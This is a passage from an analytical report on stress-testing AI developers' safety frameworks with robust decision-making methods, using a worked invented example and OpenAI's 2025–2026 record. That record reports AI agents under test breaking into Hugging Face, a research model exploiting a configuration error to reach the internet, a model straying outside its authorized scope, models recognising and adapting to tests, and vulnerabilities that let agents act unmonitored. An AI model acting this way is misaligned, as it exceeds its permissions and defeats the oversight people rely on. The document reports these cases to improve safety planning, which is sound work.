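In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 100 failures, management might obey the clause in 500 runs, of which 30 fail, and ignore it in the other 500, of which 70 fail. Removing the runs where management obeys raises density from 10 to 14 percent, while removing the 50 runs with the longest doubling times raises it only to 10.5 percent. The simplest version of PRIM therefore removes all 500 of those runs at once and loses 30 failures, even though the other cut would have lost none.

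Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested a rule that divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed. The large cut gains 4 percentage points by removing 500 runs, or 0.008 points per run. The small one gains 0.53 points by removing 50 runs, or about 0.011 per run, so PRIM makes the small cut first. In 20,000 runs of a model of the European energy system with 46 inputs of different types, PRIM found boxes with better coverage and density using this rule than using the simplest version. When all the inputs were continuous, as in the data from Bryant and Lempert, the two rules gave almost identical results. Ter Horst and colleagues report that the new rule has since become the default in the most widely used software.

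An analyst can also split the runs by hand on a yes-or-no input, such as whether management obeys the clause, and search each group separately. If the framework fails under fast growth when management ignores the clause, but only under fast growth with a close rival when management obeys it, two searches will show this more clearly than a single box could. Each group contains fewer failures, so a developer with several important yes-or-no inputs will need many more runs.

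## A worked stress test of one framework, with repairs compared

This example uses an invented framework, small enough for a reader to check every run with pencil and paper. It covers one dangerous capability, with one trigger and one safeguard. The trigger is set *g* = 2 doublings below the danger level. (Earlier formulas used *g* for a date, but here it is a distance.) Evaluation and review take 120 days, for example up to 90 days waiting for a quarterly test and 30 for staff to process and discuss the result.

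According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings of this kind, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a capability threshold.

### Fifty-four runs

Four things are uncertain:

| Input | Symbol | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the capability | *d* | 89, 131 or 200 days |
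| Elicitation gap | *u* | 0, 0.5 or 1 doubling |
| Time to build the safeguard | *s* | 60, 120 or 240 days |
| Halt clause | | In force or waived |

The doubling times are METR's estimates, with the longest rounded up. The first three inputs give 27 combinations, and running each with and without the halt clause makes 54 runs.

Let day 0 be the day on which a test could first show the trigger level. Tests understate the model by *u* doublings, so by then the model has already passed the trigger by that amount and has only *g* − *u* doublings left before the danger level. The danger arrives on day (*g* − *u*) × *d*, and the safeguard works on day 120 + *s*. The safeguard is therefore late when

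120 + *s* > (*g* − *u*) × *d*,

and without a halt, exposure time is the difference between the two sides.

With *d* = 89, *u* = 0.5 and *s* = 120, the model is 1.5 doublings below the danger level on day 0. The review ends on day 120, the trigger fires, and engineers start on the safeguard. The model reaches the danger level on day 1.5 × 89 = 133.5, less than two weeks later. The safeguard starts working on day 240, after 106.5 days of exposure.

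The example assumes that the halt clause, if in force, stops training before the danger level and keeps it stopped until the safeguard works. The developer then loses 106.5 days, but the run is not a joint failure. This assumption is generous because, with *d* = 89 and *u* = 1, training would reach the danger level on day 89, so the clause has to stop it before the review has finished. A halt that could begin only on day 120 would leave 31 days of exposure.

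The result also depends on when a halt ends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's 2025 framework as calling for a halt "until we have specified safeguards" that would meet its Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard takes less time than building one. Suppose the engineers in the run above start on day 120 and finish the specification on day 150, when training resumes. The model reaches the danger level almost at once, but the safeguard does not work until day 240, which leaves 90 days of exposure. OpenAI's framework separately requires safeguards during development at that level, which should prevent this exposure, but a programmer who coded only the halt sentence would get the wrong result.

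The table shows how many days late the safeguard is in each combination. A dash means it is on time.

| *d* | *u* | Danger arrives | *s* = 60 | *s* = 120 | *s* = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 0 | Day 178 | 2 | 62 | 182 |
| 89 | 0.5 | Day 133.5 | 46.5 | 106.5 | 226.5 |
| 89 | 1 | Day 89 | 91 | 151 | 271 |
| 131 | 0 | Day 262 | – | – | 98 |
| 131 | 0.5 | Day 196.5 | – | 43.5 | 163.5 |
| 131 | 1 | Day 131 | 49 | 109 | 229 |
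| 200 | 0 | Day 400 | – | – | – |
| 200 | 0.5 | Day 300 | – | – | 60 |
| 200 | 1 | Day 200 | – | 40 | 160 |

The safeguard is late in 18 of the 27 combinations. A halt covers the gap whenever the clause is in force, so the joint failures are the 18 of 54 runs in which the safeguard is late and the clause is not in force.

A reviewer who changed one input at a time could easily miss the problem. From the most favorable combination (*d* = 200, *u* = 0, *s* = 60), raising the elicitation gap to one doubling leaves the safeguard 20 days early, and raising the building time to 240 days leaves it 40 days early. The fastest growth alone makes it two days late. But the wide gap and the long building time together make it 160 days late, even with slow growth.

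### Searching for the failures by hand

With so few runs, a person can do by hand what PRIM does, cutting away values that leave a higher density of failures behind.

| Conditions | Runs | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 18 | 33% | 100% |
| Halt waived | 27 | 18 | 67% | 100% |
| Halt waived, *d* of 131 or less | 18 | 15 | 83% | 83% |
| Halt waived, *d* of 131 or less, *s* of 120 or more | 12 | 11 | 92% | 61% |
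| Halt waived, *d* = 89 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 50% |

The first cut removes the runs in which the halt is in force, because none of them can be a joint failure. For the second cut, the analyst can drop the slowest growth (the longest doubling time), the shortest building time or the smallest elicitation gap. Dropping the slowest growth is the best choice, because it leaves 15 failures in 18 runs, while dropping either of the others leaves 14.

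For the third cut, requiring an elicitation gap of at least 0.5 gives the same density and coverage as requiring a building time of at least 120 days. If an analyst published only the condition on building time, the developer might hire engineers when better testing would have helped as much.

The last row has a perfect density, but one of its nine failures is only two days long. If capability doubled every 90 days instead of 89, that safeguard would be ready exactly on time. The row also leaves out half of all the failures.

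The box with two conditions is probably the most useful for this developer. The framework is likely to fail if management waives the halt while capability is doubling every 131 days or faster. The box misses three failures, all with slow growth, in which either the safeguard takes 240 days and the tests understate the model's capability, or the safeguard takes 120 days and the gap is a full doubling.

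### Four repairs

The developer considers four changes, each of which alters one part of the lateness rule.

- Moving the trigger one doubling earlier makes *g* = 3.
- Halving the evaluation delay replaces 120 days with 60.
- Building the safeguard in advance makes *s* = 0, although staff still wait for the review before switching it on.
- Deleting the waiver condition keeps the halt clause in force in every run.

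| Framework | Joint failures | Joint failures over 90 days | Longest exposure | Runs with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 11 | 271 days | 18 |
| Trigger one doubling earlier | 8 | 4 | 182 days | 8 |
| Evaluation delay halved | 12 | 7 | 211 days | 12 |
| Safeguard built in advance | 3 | 0 | 31 days | 3 |
| No waiver | 0 | 0 | None | 36 |

The count for faster evaluation includes one tie. With *d* = 200, *u* = 0.5 and *s* = 240, the safeguard and the danger both arrive on day 300, and the rule treats the safeguard as on time.

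The earlier trigger gains *d* days, faster evaluation gains 60, and building in advance gains *s*. These differences explain most of the table. The earlier trigger gains more time than faster evaluation whenever capability takes more than 60 days to double, as it does in every future tested here. Building in advance gains the most time when the safeguard would have taken longest to build, so it removes the longest exposures.

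Its three remaining failures all have *d* = 89 and *u* = 1. In these cases, the danger arrives on day 89, before the review ends on day 120. The time needed to build the safeguard no longer affects whether the framework fails, but the elicitation gap, which was not part of the two-condition box, now does. A developer that repaired its framework but watched only for the old conditions could be surprised by these failures, which is why the RDM cycle tests a plan again after each revision.

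Building in advance, combined with either an earlier trigger or faster evaluation, removes every joint failure without changing the waiver. Combining an earlier trigger with faster evaluation still leaves five joint failures.

A developer could also try to cover every case by setting the trigger low enough. In the worst combination the safeguard needs 360 days, so the trigger would have to satisfy (*g* − 1) × 89 ≥ 360, which puts it just over five doublings below the danger level. If growth turned out to be slow and the tests accurate, capabilities would reach the trigger level about 1,009 days before the danger level. A safeguard that took 60 days to build would be ready more than two years before anyone needed it, and would restrict users all that time.

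Deleting the waiver gives the best safety result and by far the most halts. The halts last 116 days on average, and the longest lasts nine months. The table's count of zero joint failures assumes that management obeys the clause. If management ignored the clause whenever it would previously have used the waiver, all 18 joint failures would return. If a halt could begin only after the review, six runs would fail even if management always obeyed.

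### Two ways to rank the repairs

Counting joint failures is a form of satisficing, which means meeting a minimum standard in as many futures as possible. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who pointed out in 1956 that people often look for an option that meets their requirements rather than the best one. Here a run meets the standard if it is not a joint failure. The framework without a waiver meets it in all 54 runs, building in advance in 51, the earlier trigger in 46, faster evaluation in 42, and the unchanged framework in 36.

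This count ignores what the repairs cost. It also treats a two-day exposure and a 271-day exposure as equally bad.

Regret accounts for both. In this example, an option's regret in a given future is its cost minus the lowest cost of any option in that future.

Under the minimax regret rule, an analyst finds each option's largest regret across all the futures, then picks the option with the smallest such value. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) puts the underlying question as "how much better could we have done?" and uses the rule to choose among climate policies when experts disagree about which economic model is right.

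Calculating regret requires costs, which are also invented. A day of exposure and a day of halt each cost one point. Moving the trigger costs a further 30 points because the developer restricts users sooner. Faster evaluation costs 10 for extra staff, and building in advance costs 100 because the developer pays for a safeguard it may not need for years. Deleting the waiver costs nothing until a halt begins. Because exposure and halts cost the same, the two runs of each combination have equal costs, so 27 calculations are enough.

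Every option's largest regret occurs at one of two combinations. The easy one has *d* = 200, *u* = 0 and *s* = 60, and the hard one has *d* = 89, *u* = 1 and *s* = 240.

| Framework | Runs without joint failure | Cost, easy combination | Cost, hard combination | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36 | 0 | 271 | 140 |
| Trigger one doubling earlier | 46 | 30 | 212 | 81 |
| Evaluation delay halved | 42 | 10 | 221 | 90 |
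| Safeguard built in advance | 51 | 100 | 131 | 100 |
| No waiver | 54 | 0 | 271 | 140 |

In the hard combination, the lowest available cost is 131, so the earlier trigger has a regret of 212 − 131 = 81. In the easy combination, the lowest cost is 0, so building in advance has a regret of 100.

The earlier trigger has the smallest maximum regret, although it ranked third by satisficing. The framework without a waiver falls from first place to joint last because it replaces each day of exposure with a day of halt, and this scale weights the two equally. Building in advance drops from second place to third because it incurs 100 points even in futures where the old framework would have worked.

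### Choosing a criterion

McPhail and colleagues advise planners to use satisficing when there is a hard requirement and regret when they worry about spending too much. Their example is a city's water supply. The city must not run out of water, so planners can use satisficing to check whether a plan meets demand. If they also worry about building expensive infrastructure that nobody needs, they can use regret to measure the overspending.

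A developer could apply both criteria in turn. If the danger is stolen model weights, it might first require success in at least 50 of the 54 runs. Only two repairs meet that requirement, building in advance and deleting the waiver, and building in advance has the lower maximum regret (100 against 140). A developer whose worst case was a few weeks of minor misuse could reasonably skip the success requirement and choose the earlier trigger.

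McPhail and colleagues point out that if one option does better than another in every future, all the usual measures of robustness rank the pair the same way. The earlier trigger never leaves more exposure than faster evaluation in these 27 combinations, so a developer that cares only about exposure can prefer it without first choosing a measure. The comparison is less clear when costs are included, because faster evaluation costs 20 points less in the futures where neither repair leaves any exposure. An equally weighted average over all 27 combinations puts faster evaluation slightly ahead, at 52 points against 53.

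The assumed penalties matter as much as the criterion. If building in advance carried a penalty of less than 90.5 points, it would replace the earlier trigger as the choice under minimax regret. If each day of a halt carried a penalty of only a tenth of a point, deleting the waiver would have the lowest penalty in every future and be the best choice under both criteria. People who disagree about the waiver may therefore be disagreeing about how harmful a halt is, and it would be more useful for them to debate that directly.

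The limit used for satisficing can even decide which option ranks first. If the total cost must be no more than 100 points, building in advance meets the requirement in 24 of the 27 combinations, more than any other option. With a limit of 99, it meets the requirement in none of them, while the counts for the other options stay the same. A ranking that changes because of one point is not worth much, so the analyst should try several limits before reporting results.

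Studies of real or realistic problems have reached mixed conclusions about how much the choice of method matters. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) studied a problem close to this one, a simple simulated system whose danger threshold is poorly understood. They compared a robust approach with maximizing expected value and with the precautionary principle, and McPhail and colleagues report that the three gave similar results. Other studies in McPhail and colleagues' review found that the robustness measure could considerably change which option was chosen. In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, Sangiorgio and Castelletti (2025) studied two real water systems and found that when the futures vary widely, the way analysts search for good options can also have a large effect, depending on the robustness measure.

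That last finding applies to the size of each repair. The example compares moving the trigger one doubling earlier with halving the evaluation delay, but a developer could instead move the trigger by half a doubling or cut the delay by three-quarters. The developer should adjust both sizes before choosing between the repairs.

Philosophers also dispute whether satisficing is a good rule. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine the case for it under deep uncertainty, with RDM in mind. A developer that reports both measures, as Sytsma did for automation policy, does not have to wait for philosophers to settle this.

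### How an unused option can change the winner

Minimax regret avoids one fault of judging options by their worst cost. If a disaster has a high cost under every option, the worst-cost rule selects whichever option is slightly less bad in that disaster, even if it does much worse in every other future. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, tested both rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely futures, and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with the worst-cost rule, a reduction of about 4 percent.

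This rule is also flawed, because adding an option nobody chooses can change the winner. Suppose the developer considers building the safeguard in advance and leaving it on without waiting for a review. This leaves no exposure and costs 105 points in every future, 5 more than ordinary building in advance, because it restricts users sooner. Its largest regret is 105, so it does not win. But it lowers the best available cost in the hard combination from 131 to 105, which raises the earlier trigger's regret from 81 to 107. Ordinary building in advance still has a largest regret of 100, so it now wins.

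Anderson and Zachary warn that this lets firms game the process when they submit competing projects. A safety team that wanted the company to build in advance could get that result by adding the always-on version to the list, without expecting anyone to adopt it.

Adding a future can have the same effect. If the analyst also tries a building time of 360 days, the earlier trigger has a loss of 332 points when *d* = 89 and *u* = 1, while the loss from building in advance is still 131. The earlier trigger's largest regret rises to 201, so building in advance becomes the minimax-regret choice. Anderson and Zachary argue that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

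The developer can limit both problems by fixing the options and ranges before calculating any regrets, and by publishing the costs for all the combinations. RDM analysts also often use a milder criterion, counting the futures in which an option's regret stays below a limit, so that the hardest future counts no more than any other. With a limit of 50 points, the earlier trigger passes in 25 of the 27 combinations, faster evaluation in 22, the unchanged framework and the one without a waiver in 16 each, and building in advance in 6.

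### A sign that the framework is entering its failure region

The developer cannot observe the danger level directly, but it can measure how fast its models are improving. Rearranging the lateness rule gives the shortest doubling time at which the safeguard is still on time:

*d*\* = (120 + *s*)/(*g* − *u*).

For the unchanged framework, the values of *d*\* in days are:

| Elicitation gap | *s* = 60 | *s* = 120 | *s* = 240 |
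|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 120 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 160 | 240 |
| 1 | 180 | 240 | 360 |

A developer that expects a gap of half a doubling and a building time of 120 days should therefore watch for a measured doubling time below 160 days. If the doubling time drops below 160 days before the safeguard exists, the framework depends entirely on its halt clause. AISI's estimate for cyber skills fell below 160 days within about three months, from 8 months (about 243 days) to 4.7 months (about 143 days).

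The measurement lags behind events, because a developer knows how long a doubling took only after it has ended. A constant elicitation gap does not distort the measurement, since every model scores too low by the same amount, but a widening gap makes growth look slower than it is. Both errors make the sign appear late, so it would be prudent to act before the measured doubling time falls to 160 days, perhaps at 200.

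The natural response is to start building the safeguard at once. If half of a 120-day safeguard is already finished, 60 days of work remain, and the threshold for doubling time drops from 160 days to 120. A developer whose models double every 131 days would then be back on the safe side.

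## Checking the results, and objections to the method

An analyst can check a simulation of a safety framework by comparing the simulated futures with what has already happened. Waiting to see whether its predictions come true would not work, because the simulation is not a forecast. If none of the futures resembles the actual history, the model lacks something that mattered. A match supports the model less strongly than a mismatch counts against it, because a model with enough adjustable inputs can fit almost any short history.

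### OpenAI's record from June 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI is a good test case because within a year and a half it declared new capability levels, had serious incidents and paused training.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI prepares safeguards as its models approach High in biology |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High in cyber for the first time, as a precaution |
| July 2026 | AI agents in an OpenAI test break into an outside company's systems |
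| August 7 | OpenAI warns that Astra may be Critical in cyber |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
| September 1 | OpenAI designates Astra Critical in cyber |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again after another incident and shelves a planned release |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training |
| Early November | OpenAI presents a second model at the Critical level, GPT-6 Cyber |

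OpenAI's cyber rating went from High to Critical in 208 days. OpenAI defines these levels in words, so nobody knows how many doublings, *K*, separate them. If growth is steady, the doubling time is 208/*K* days, which gives 208 days for one doubling, 104 for two and 52 for four. Only the last value lies outside the range of 70 to 490 days suggested earlier for cyber, and it would rise to 104 if two of the four doublings came in a sudden jump. The model can therefore produce the 208-day interval in so many ways that the match is little evidence for the model.

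The suggested range also came partly from measurements made in 2026, so this check uses some of the same evidence twice. A fairer check uses only what people knew beforehand. In November 2025, AISI put the cyber doubling time at 8 months, or about 243 days. A range from half to twice that estimate is about 122 to 486 days. If the levels are two doublings apart, the fastest steady path reaches Critical on October 6, five weeks after OpenAI declared it. An analyst could have matched the real date only by including futures with a jump or a change of pace.

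The order of the ratings is more informative. OpenAI says its models were approaching High for biology in June 2025, about eight months before its first High rating in cyber. But cyber reached Critical first. By September 2026, biology had been near or above High for more than a year, and OpenAI does not appear to have rated it Critical. A simulation cannot reproduce this reversal if both domains grow at the same rate and have the same distance between levels. It must give cyber either faster growth or a shorter distance from High to Critical.

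The safeguards also arrived faster than in the worked example. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, describes significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. If the warning of August 7 was the trigger, OpenAI had them ready within 27 days, while the shortest building time in the example was 60 days. The engineers had probably done much of the work before the warning. A simulation in which all work starts at the trigger would leave out that earlier work.

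A later model suggests roughly where a simulated trigger might be set. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, scored 32.1 percent on a hacking benchmark, while Astra scored 42.4 percent and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent. A trigger between 32.1 and 42.4 percent would reproduce all three ratings, although OpenAI's written definitions do not refer to such a score.

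### Harm before any decision to deploy

The July incident is a bigger problem for the worked example. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the model involved as unreleased. The worked example includes no such event. Its tests only measure how capable a model is, so they can be late or wrong but cannot hurt anyone.

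OpenAI's written rules had a similar gap. They required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and the company did not declare any model Critical until about seven weeks after the incident.

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from later tests that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This is the company's assessment of its own work, but if it is correct, working safeguards already existed and did not cover the test. A simulation with one completion date per safeguard would then record no exposure that July.

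The simulation should therefore track protection separately at each stage. OpenAI's November text lists containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. For the research stage, a simple rule gives every test run a chance *p* of reaching an outside system. In *n* independent runs, the chance of at least one such incident is

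1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

OpenAI has since built a test that resembles the July incident. The Insider reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber went beyond its limits in about 5 percent of trials and GPT-6 Cyber in less than 1 percent. At a rate of 5 percent, at least one violation is more likely than not within 14 runs, and at 1 percent, within 69. A developer that runs thousands of agents should expect violations at either rate and needs containment that can stop them. OpenAI is concerned that models recognize a test and change their behavior, so the true rates may be higher.

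The risk of harm during testing can change which repair looks best. Frequent tests shorten the wait for a trigger but give a model more chances to do damage. If each round of testing has a 1 percent chance of an incident, the chance of at least one incident per year is 3.9 percent with quarterly testing and 11.4 percent with monthly testing. Building a safeguard in advance helps only if staff switch it on during tests, and in the worked example they first wait 120 days for the review. Evaluators sometimes have to leave filters and refusal training off because these hide the capability being tested. They can still isolate and monitor the test, so the simulation should treat isolation and monitoring as separate safeguards.

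### Pauses, repairs and changing rules

OpenAI's pauses worked differently from the halts in the worked example. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The second pause had no capability trigger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That happened on September 20, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests.

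In the worked example, halts last 116 days on average when the halt clause always applies. The real pauses may have been short because the repairs were quick or because a company with close rivals could not accept longer ones, and the dates fit both explanations. An analyst should run one version in which a halt lasts until the safeguard works, and another in which management ends it after a few weeks whether or not the safeguard works.

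The developer may also believe a safeguard works before it does. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The simulation should therefore give each safeguard separate dates for when the developer declares it ready and when it is strong enough.

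Incident counts can be too low for similar reasons. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, as part of a review that began after July. An analyst who set *p* using only the incidents known in July would probably have chosen too low a value.

OpenAI was also rewriting its rules during this period, which a simulation with a fixed framework leaves out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, so safeguards can slow capability growth. If the overhead applied to all research computing, and progress were proportional to the computing that remained, a doubling time of 89 days would become 107 days. The true effect is probably smaller, since neither assumption is likely to hold fully.

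### A share of failures is not a probability

Critics of exploratory modeling can fairly say that its percentages are easy to misread, because the share of runs that fail depends on which values are tested, even when the framework stays the same. In the worked example, 18 of 54 runs fail, or 33 percent. Adding a doubling time of 400 days brings the total to 72 runs. None of the 18 new runs fails, because the danger arrives on day 400 at the earliest and even the slowest safeguard is ready on day 360, so the share drops to 25 percent. Adding a doubling time of 45 days instead would raise it to 37.5 percent.

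The conditions for failure are more robust. With the 400-day runs included, the box defined by two conditions (the halt is waived and the doubling time is 131 days or less) still has 15 failures in 18 runs and contains 83 percent of all failures.

But the conditions still depend partly on the analyst's choices. Coverage and density are also shares of runs, so the values chosen for the runs act as probabilities that nobody has stated or defended. Suppose the analyst had tried building times of 60, 240 and 360 days instead of 60, 120 and 240. After removing the runs with the halt in force, the analyst would do best to drop the shortest building time, which leaves 17 failures in 18 runs. Dropping the slowest growth instead leaves 16 failures. The main condition for the developer to watch would therefore change from fast growth to slow building.

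The lateness rule does not depend on these choices. If a simulation is simple enough to yield such a rule, the analyst should publish the rule along with the box. With a larger simulation, the analyst can repeat the search with several sampling methods and give most weight to the conditions that keep appearing.

Readers can apply their own probabilities to the finished runs. With the halt waived, the framework fails in 9 of 9 runs at a doubling time of 89 days, 6 of 9 at 131 days and 3 of 9 at 200 days. Two readers who accept the same simulation but disagree about growth can therefore reach different estimates. One who gives the slowest growth an 80 percent chance, the other two rates 10 percent each, and equal weight to everything else would put the probability of failure at 43 percent. One who gives the fastest growth 80 percent and the other two 10 percent each would put it at 90 percent.

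RDM also reduces the number of probabilities people have to supply. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) illustrates this with a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. Planners want at least a 95 percent chance of meeting all demand in any given year. A model divides possible climates into those too dry to meet this target and those wet enough, so climate scientists only have to estimate the probability of each group.

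Helgeson points out that such a coarse division can put very different outcomes in the same group. The two-condition box includes runs with no exposure and a run with 271 days of it. Even with a perfect estimate of the box's probability, a developer would not know how much harm to expect.

### When the structure of the model is wrong

Before July 2026, an analyst could have simulated 100,000 futures in which harm came only from late safeguards, and described the region of failure in great detail. More runs would have reduced the sampling error, but they would not have shown that the tests themselves were dangerous.

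A common remedy is to build several models that work differently. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) treats the use of several models as central to the approach. In a 2012 review of RAND's work for the US Department of Defense, Paul Davis recommends using both theory-driven and data-driven analysis and suggests that competition between them can stimulate progress.

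An alternative model of the worked example could replace steady growth with a jump. If a capability is 3.5 doublings below the danger level and a new AI model adds four, the capability passes the trigger, the earlier trigger from the list of repairs, and the danger level on the same day. The table compares this with steady growth at 89 days per doubling. In both cases, the elicitation gap is half a doubling, the safeguard takes 120 days to build, and there is no halt.

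| Framework | Exposure with steady growth | Exposure after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 106.5 days | 240 days |
| Trigger one doubling earlier | 17.5 days | 240 days |
| Evaluation delay halved | 46.5 days | 180 days |
| Safeguard built in advance | None | 120 days |

The earlier trigger removes most of the exposure when growth is steady, but none after the jump. Building in advance does best under both models, which is a better reason to choose it than a high score under one. The remaining 120 days of exposure exist only because staff must wait for the review before switching the safeguard on.

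*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* describes a procedure epidemiologists use to compare rival models. Several teams project the same scenarios, discuss the results to find differences caused by reading the wording differently, and then run a second round. Simple scenarios allow more teams to take part. In a test of a safety framework, one team might take a "significant lead" to mean three months while another takes it to mean six. Once both teams have run both readings, any remaining disagreement is about how AI development works.

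Rival teams can still overlook the same problems, especially if they all rely on METR's measurements and none has considered what happens inside a test environment. It would help to ask the people who run the tests what has gone wrong before, including near misses that never became public.

The search algorithm is easier to check than the model, because an analyst can test it on a problem with a known answer. Ter Horst and colleagues found only four earlier comparisons of scenario discovery algorithms, each with its own improvised test cases, and they propose a standard set of shapes instead. For a framework, an analyst could label a run as a failure whenever the doubling time is below 100 days and the elicitation gap is above half a doubling, then add ten irrelevant inputs. If PRIM does not recover the two conditions, the analyst has little reason to trust its answer on the real runs. Steinmann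 and colleagues note that there has been little work on evaluating scenarios after they are generated.

### The dispute over robust satisficing

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two challenges to robust satisficing. One is that the rule may implicitly rely on probabilities, although deep uncertainty is supposed to mean that nobody has them. For example, building in advance succeeds in 51 of the 54 runs, but this is reassuring only if the other three are not especially likely. All three combine a waived halt, a doubling time of 89 days and an elicitation gap of one doubling, so the 51 successes would not reassure someone who thinks those conditions describe the present.

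Another objection is that satisficing settles for good enough. Suppose two frameworks cost the same and both meet a 30-day limit on exposure in every future, but the first always leaves 29 days of exposure and the second leaves none. Satisficing treats them as equal, although everyone would prefer the second. Applying satisficing first and regret second, as in the worked example, avoids this problem.

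Defenders of expected utility hold that a rational decision maker assigns each outcome a probability and a value, then picks the option with the best average. They can argue that choosing a repair implies probabilities whether or not the developer states them. In the worked example, building in advance loses 100 points in the easy case and 131 in the hard one, while the earlier trigger loses 30 and 212. If these are the only two possible cases, building in advance has the lower average loss only if the hard case has more than about a 46 percent chance. A developer that chooses to build in advance is acting as if it believed this, so it might as well state that belief and defend it.

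The developer could answer that it has no such belief and would be making the number up. Decision theorists have rules for this situation too, and Helgeson mentions several that replace the single probability with a set of probabilities. If the developer's advisers put the probability of the hard case anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, a cautious rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case average loss in that range. Both options do worst at 70 percent, where building in advance loses about 122 points on average and the earlier trigger loses about 157, so under this rule the developer would build in advance.

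Much of the disagreement goes away if RDM is not mainly a rule for choosing. According to Helgeson, such methods often have no discernible decision rule and contribute most earlier, when people decide which options to consider and how to divide up the possible futures. Decision theory generally starts after that work is done. A defender of expected utility could use the simulation to find that the review delay matters, add a repair for it, and then assign probabilities.

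### Frameworks tuned to a known test

A developer that knows the test in advance can choose numbers that barely pass it. In the worked example, setting the trigger just over five doublings below the danger level prevents every joint failure, even with the halt waived. But the test includes no doubling time shorter than 89 days. With a doubling time of 60 days, in the worst combination, the danger arrives on day 243 and the safeguard arrives on day 360, so the same framework leaves 117 days of exposure.

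AI developers have this problem with their own models. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarizes a December text by OpenAI on the limits of fixed safety tests. Repeated tests cover only known risks in selected environments, and models can recognize the patterns and adjust their answers to score better. OpenAI still uses fixed tests to compare generations of models and check whether fixes worked, but it combines them with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for violations.

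An outside reviewer could examine frameworks in much the same way, using one published set of futures to compare versions, a record of what the developer did, and an independent team that looks for new ways to make the rules fail. The team's findings would show that a failure is possible but not how often to expect it. OpenAI describes its AI auditors as having the same limitation.

The reviewer can also publish the ranges but keep the test futures secret. If a framework succeeds in 98 percent of 1,000 published futures but only 80 percent of 1,000 new ones drawn the same way, the difference is far too large to be chance, and its drafters have probably fitted it to the published set. If the drafters improve the framework until it also succeeds in the new futures, they have made it better. Some of the new futures should lie outside the published ranges, because a developer can tune to the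 edges of a range without knowing any individual future.

### Evidence that the method helps people decide

Researchers have tested parts of the method on people, though not on AI developers. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments and a series of structured interviews with decision makers. The experiments examined input rotation, the technique behind PCA-PRIM. People preferred the simpler, more accurate scenarios that rotation produced, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. This supports giving PRIM a sum such as testing delay plus building time, since both are durations.

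In the interviews, the experts compared scenarios from simulation with scenarios from traditional qualitative planning. They found the qualitative ones easier to understand and most useful for deciding what the analysis should cover. They thought the simulated ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding tradeoffs and choosing between options. A developer could therefore use written stories or a tabletop exercise to decide what to simulate, then use the simulation to compare repairs.

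In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) examined whether such tools change decisions. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and great uncertainty. One group used a decision tool built around scenarios, and the other used one built around forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures.

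Focusing more on the worst futures is not always better. In the worked example, a developer that considered only the hard combination would spend 100 points on a safeguard that is unnecessary in the easy one. Lempert, who helped create RDM, is also an author of both studies, so independent replications would be welcome. Neither result is much evidence of what executives do when a simulation favors delaying a profitable product.

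### What an outside reviewer should demand

A common practice is for analysts to show a policymaker their main assumptions and present the results once the policymaker has accepted them. Davis considers this inadequate, even if the assumptions are reasonable. Analysts should also make sure that leaving something out because it is uncertain does not critically affect the conclusions, and they should identify reasonable hedges. To judge whether a framework's stress test meets this standard, an outside reviewer needs several things from the developer:

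- The code and the stored random draws, so that the reviewer can reproduce every run and then try other assumptions. If some inputs are confidential, the developer can publish the code with invented values and let the reviewer run the real ones under a confidentiality agreement.
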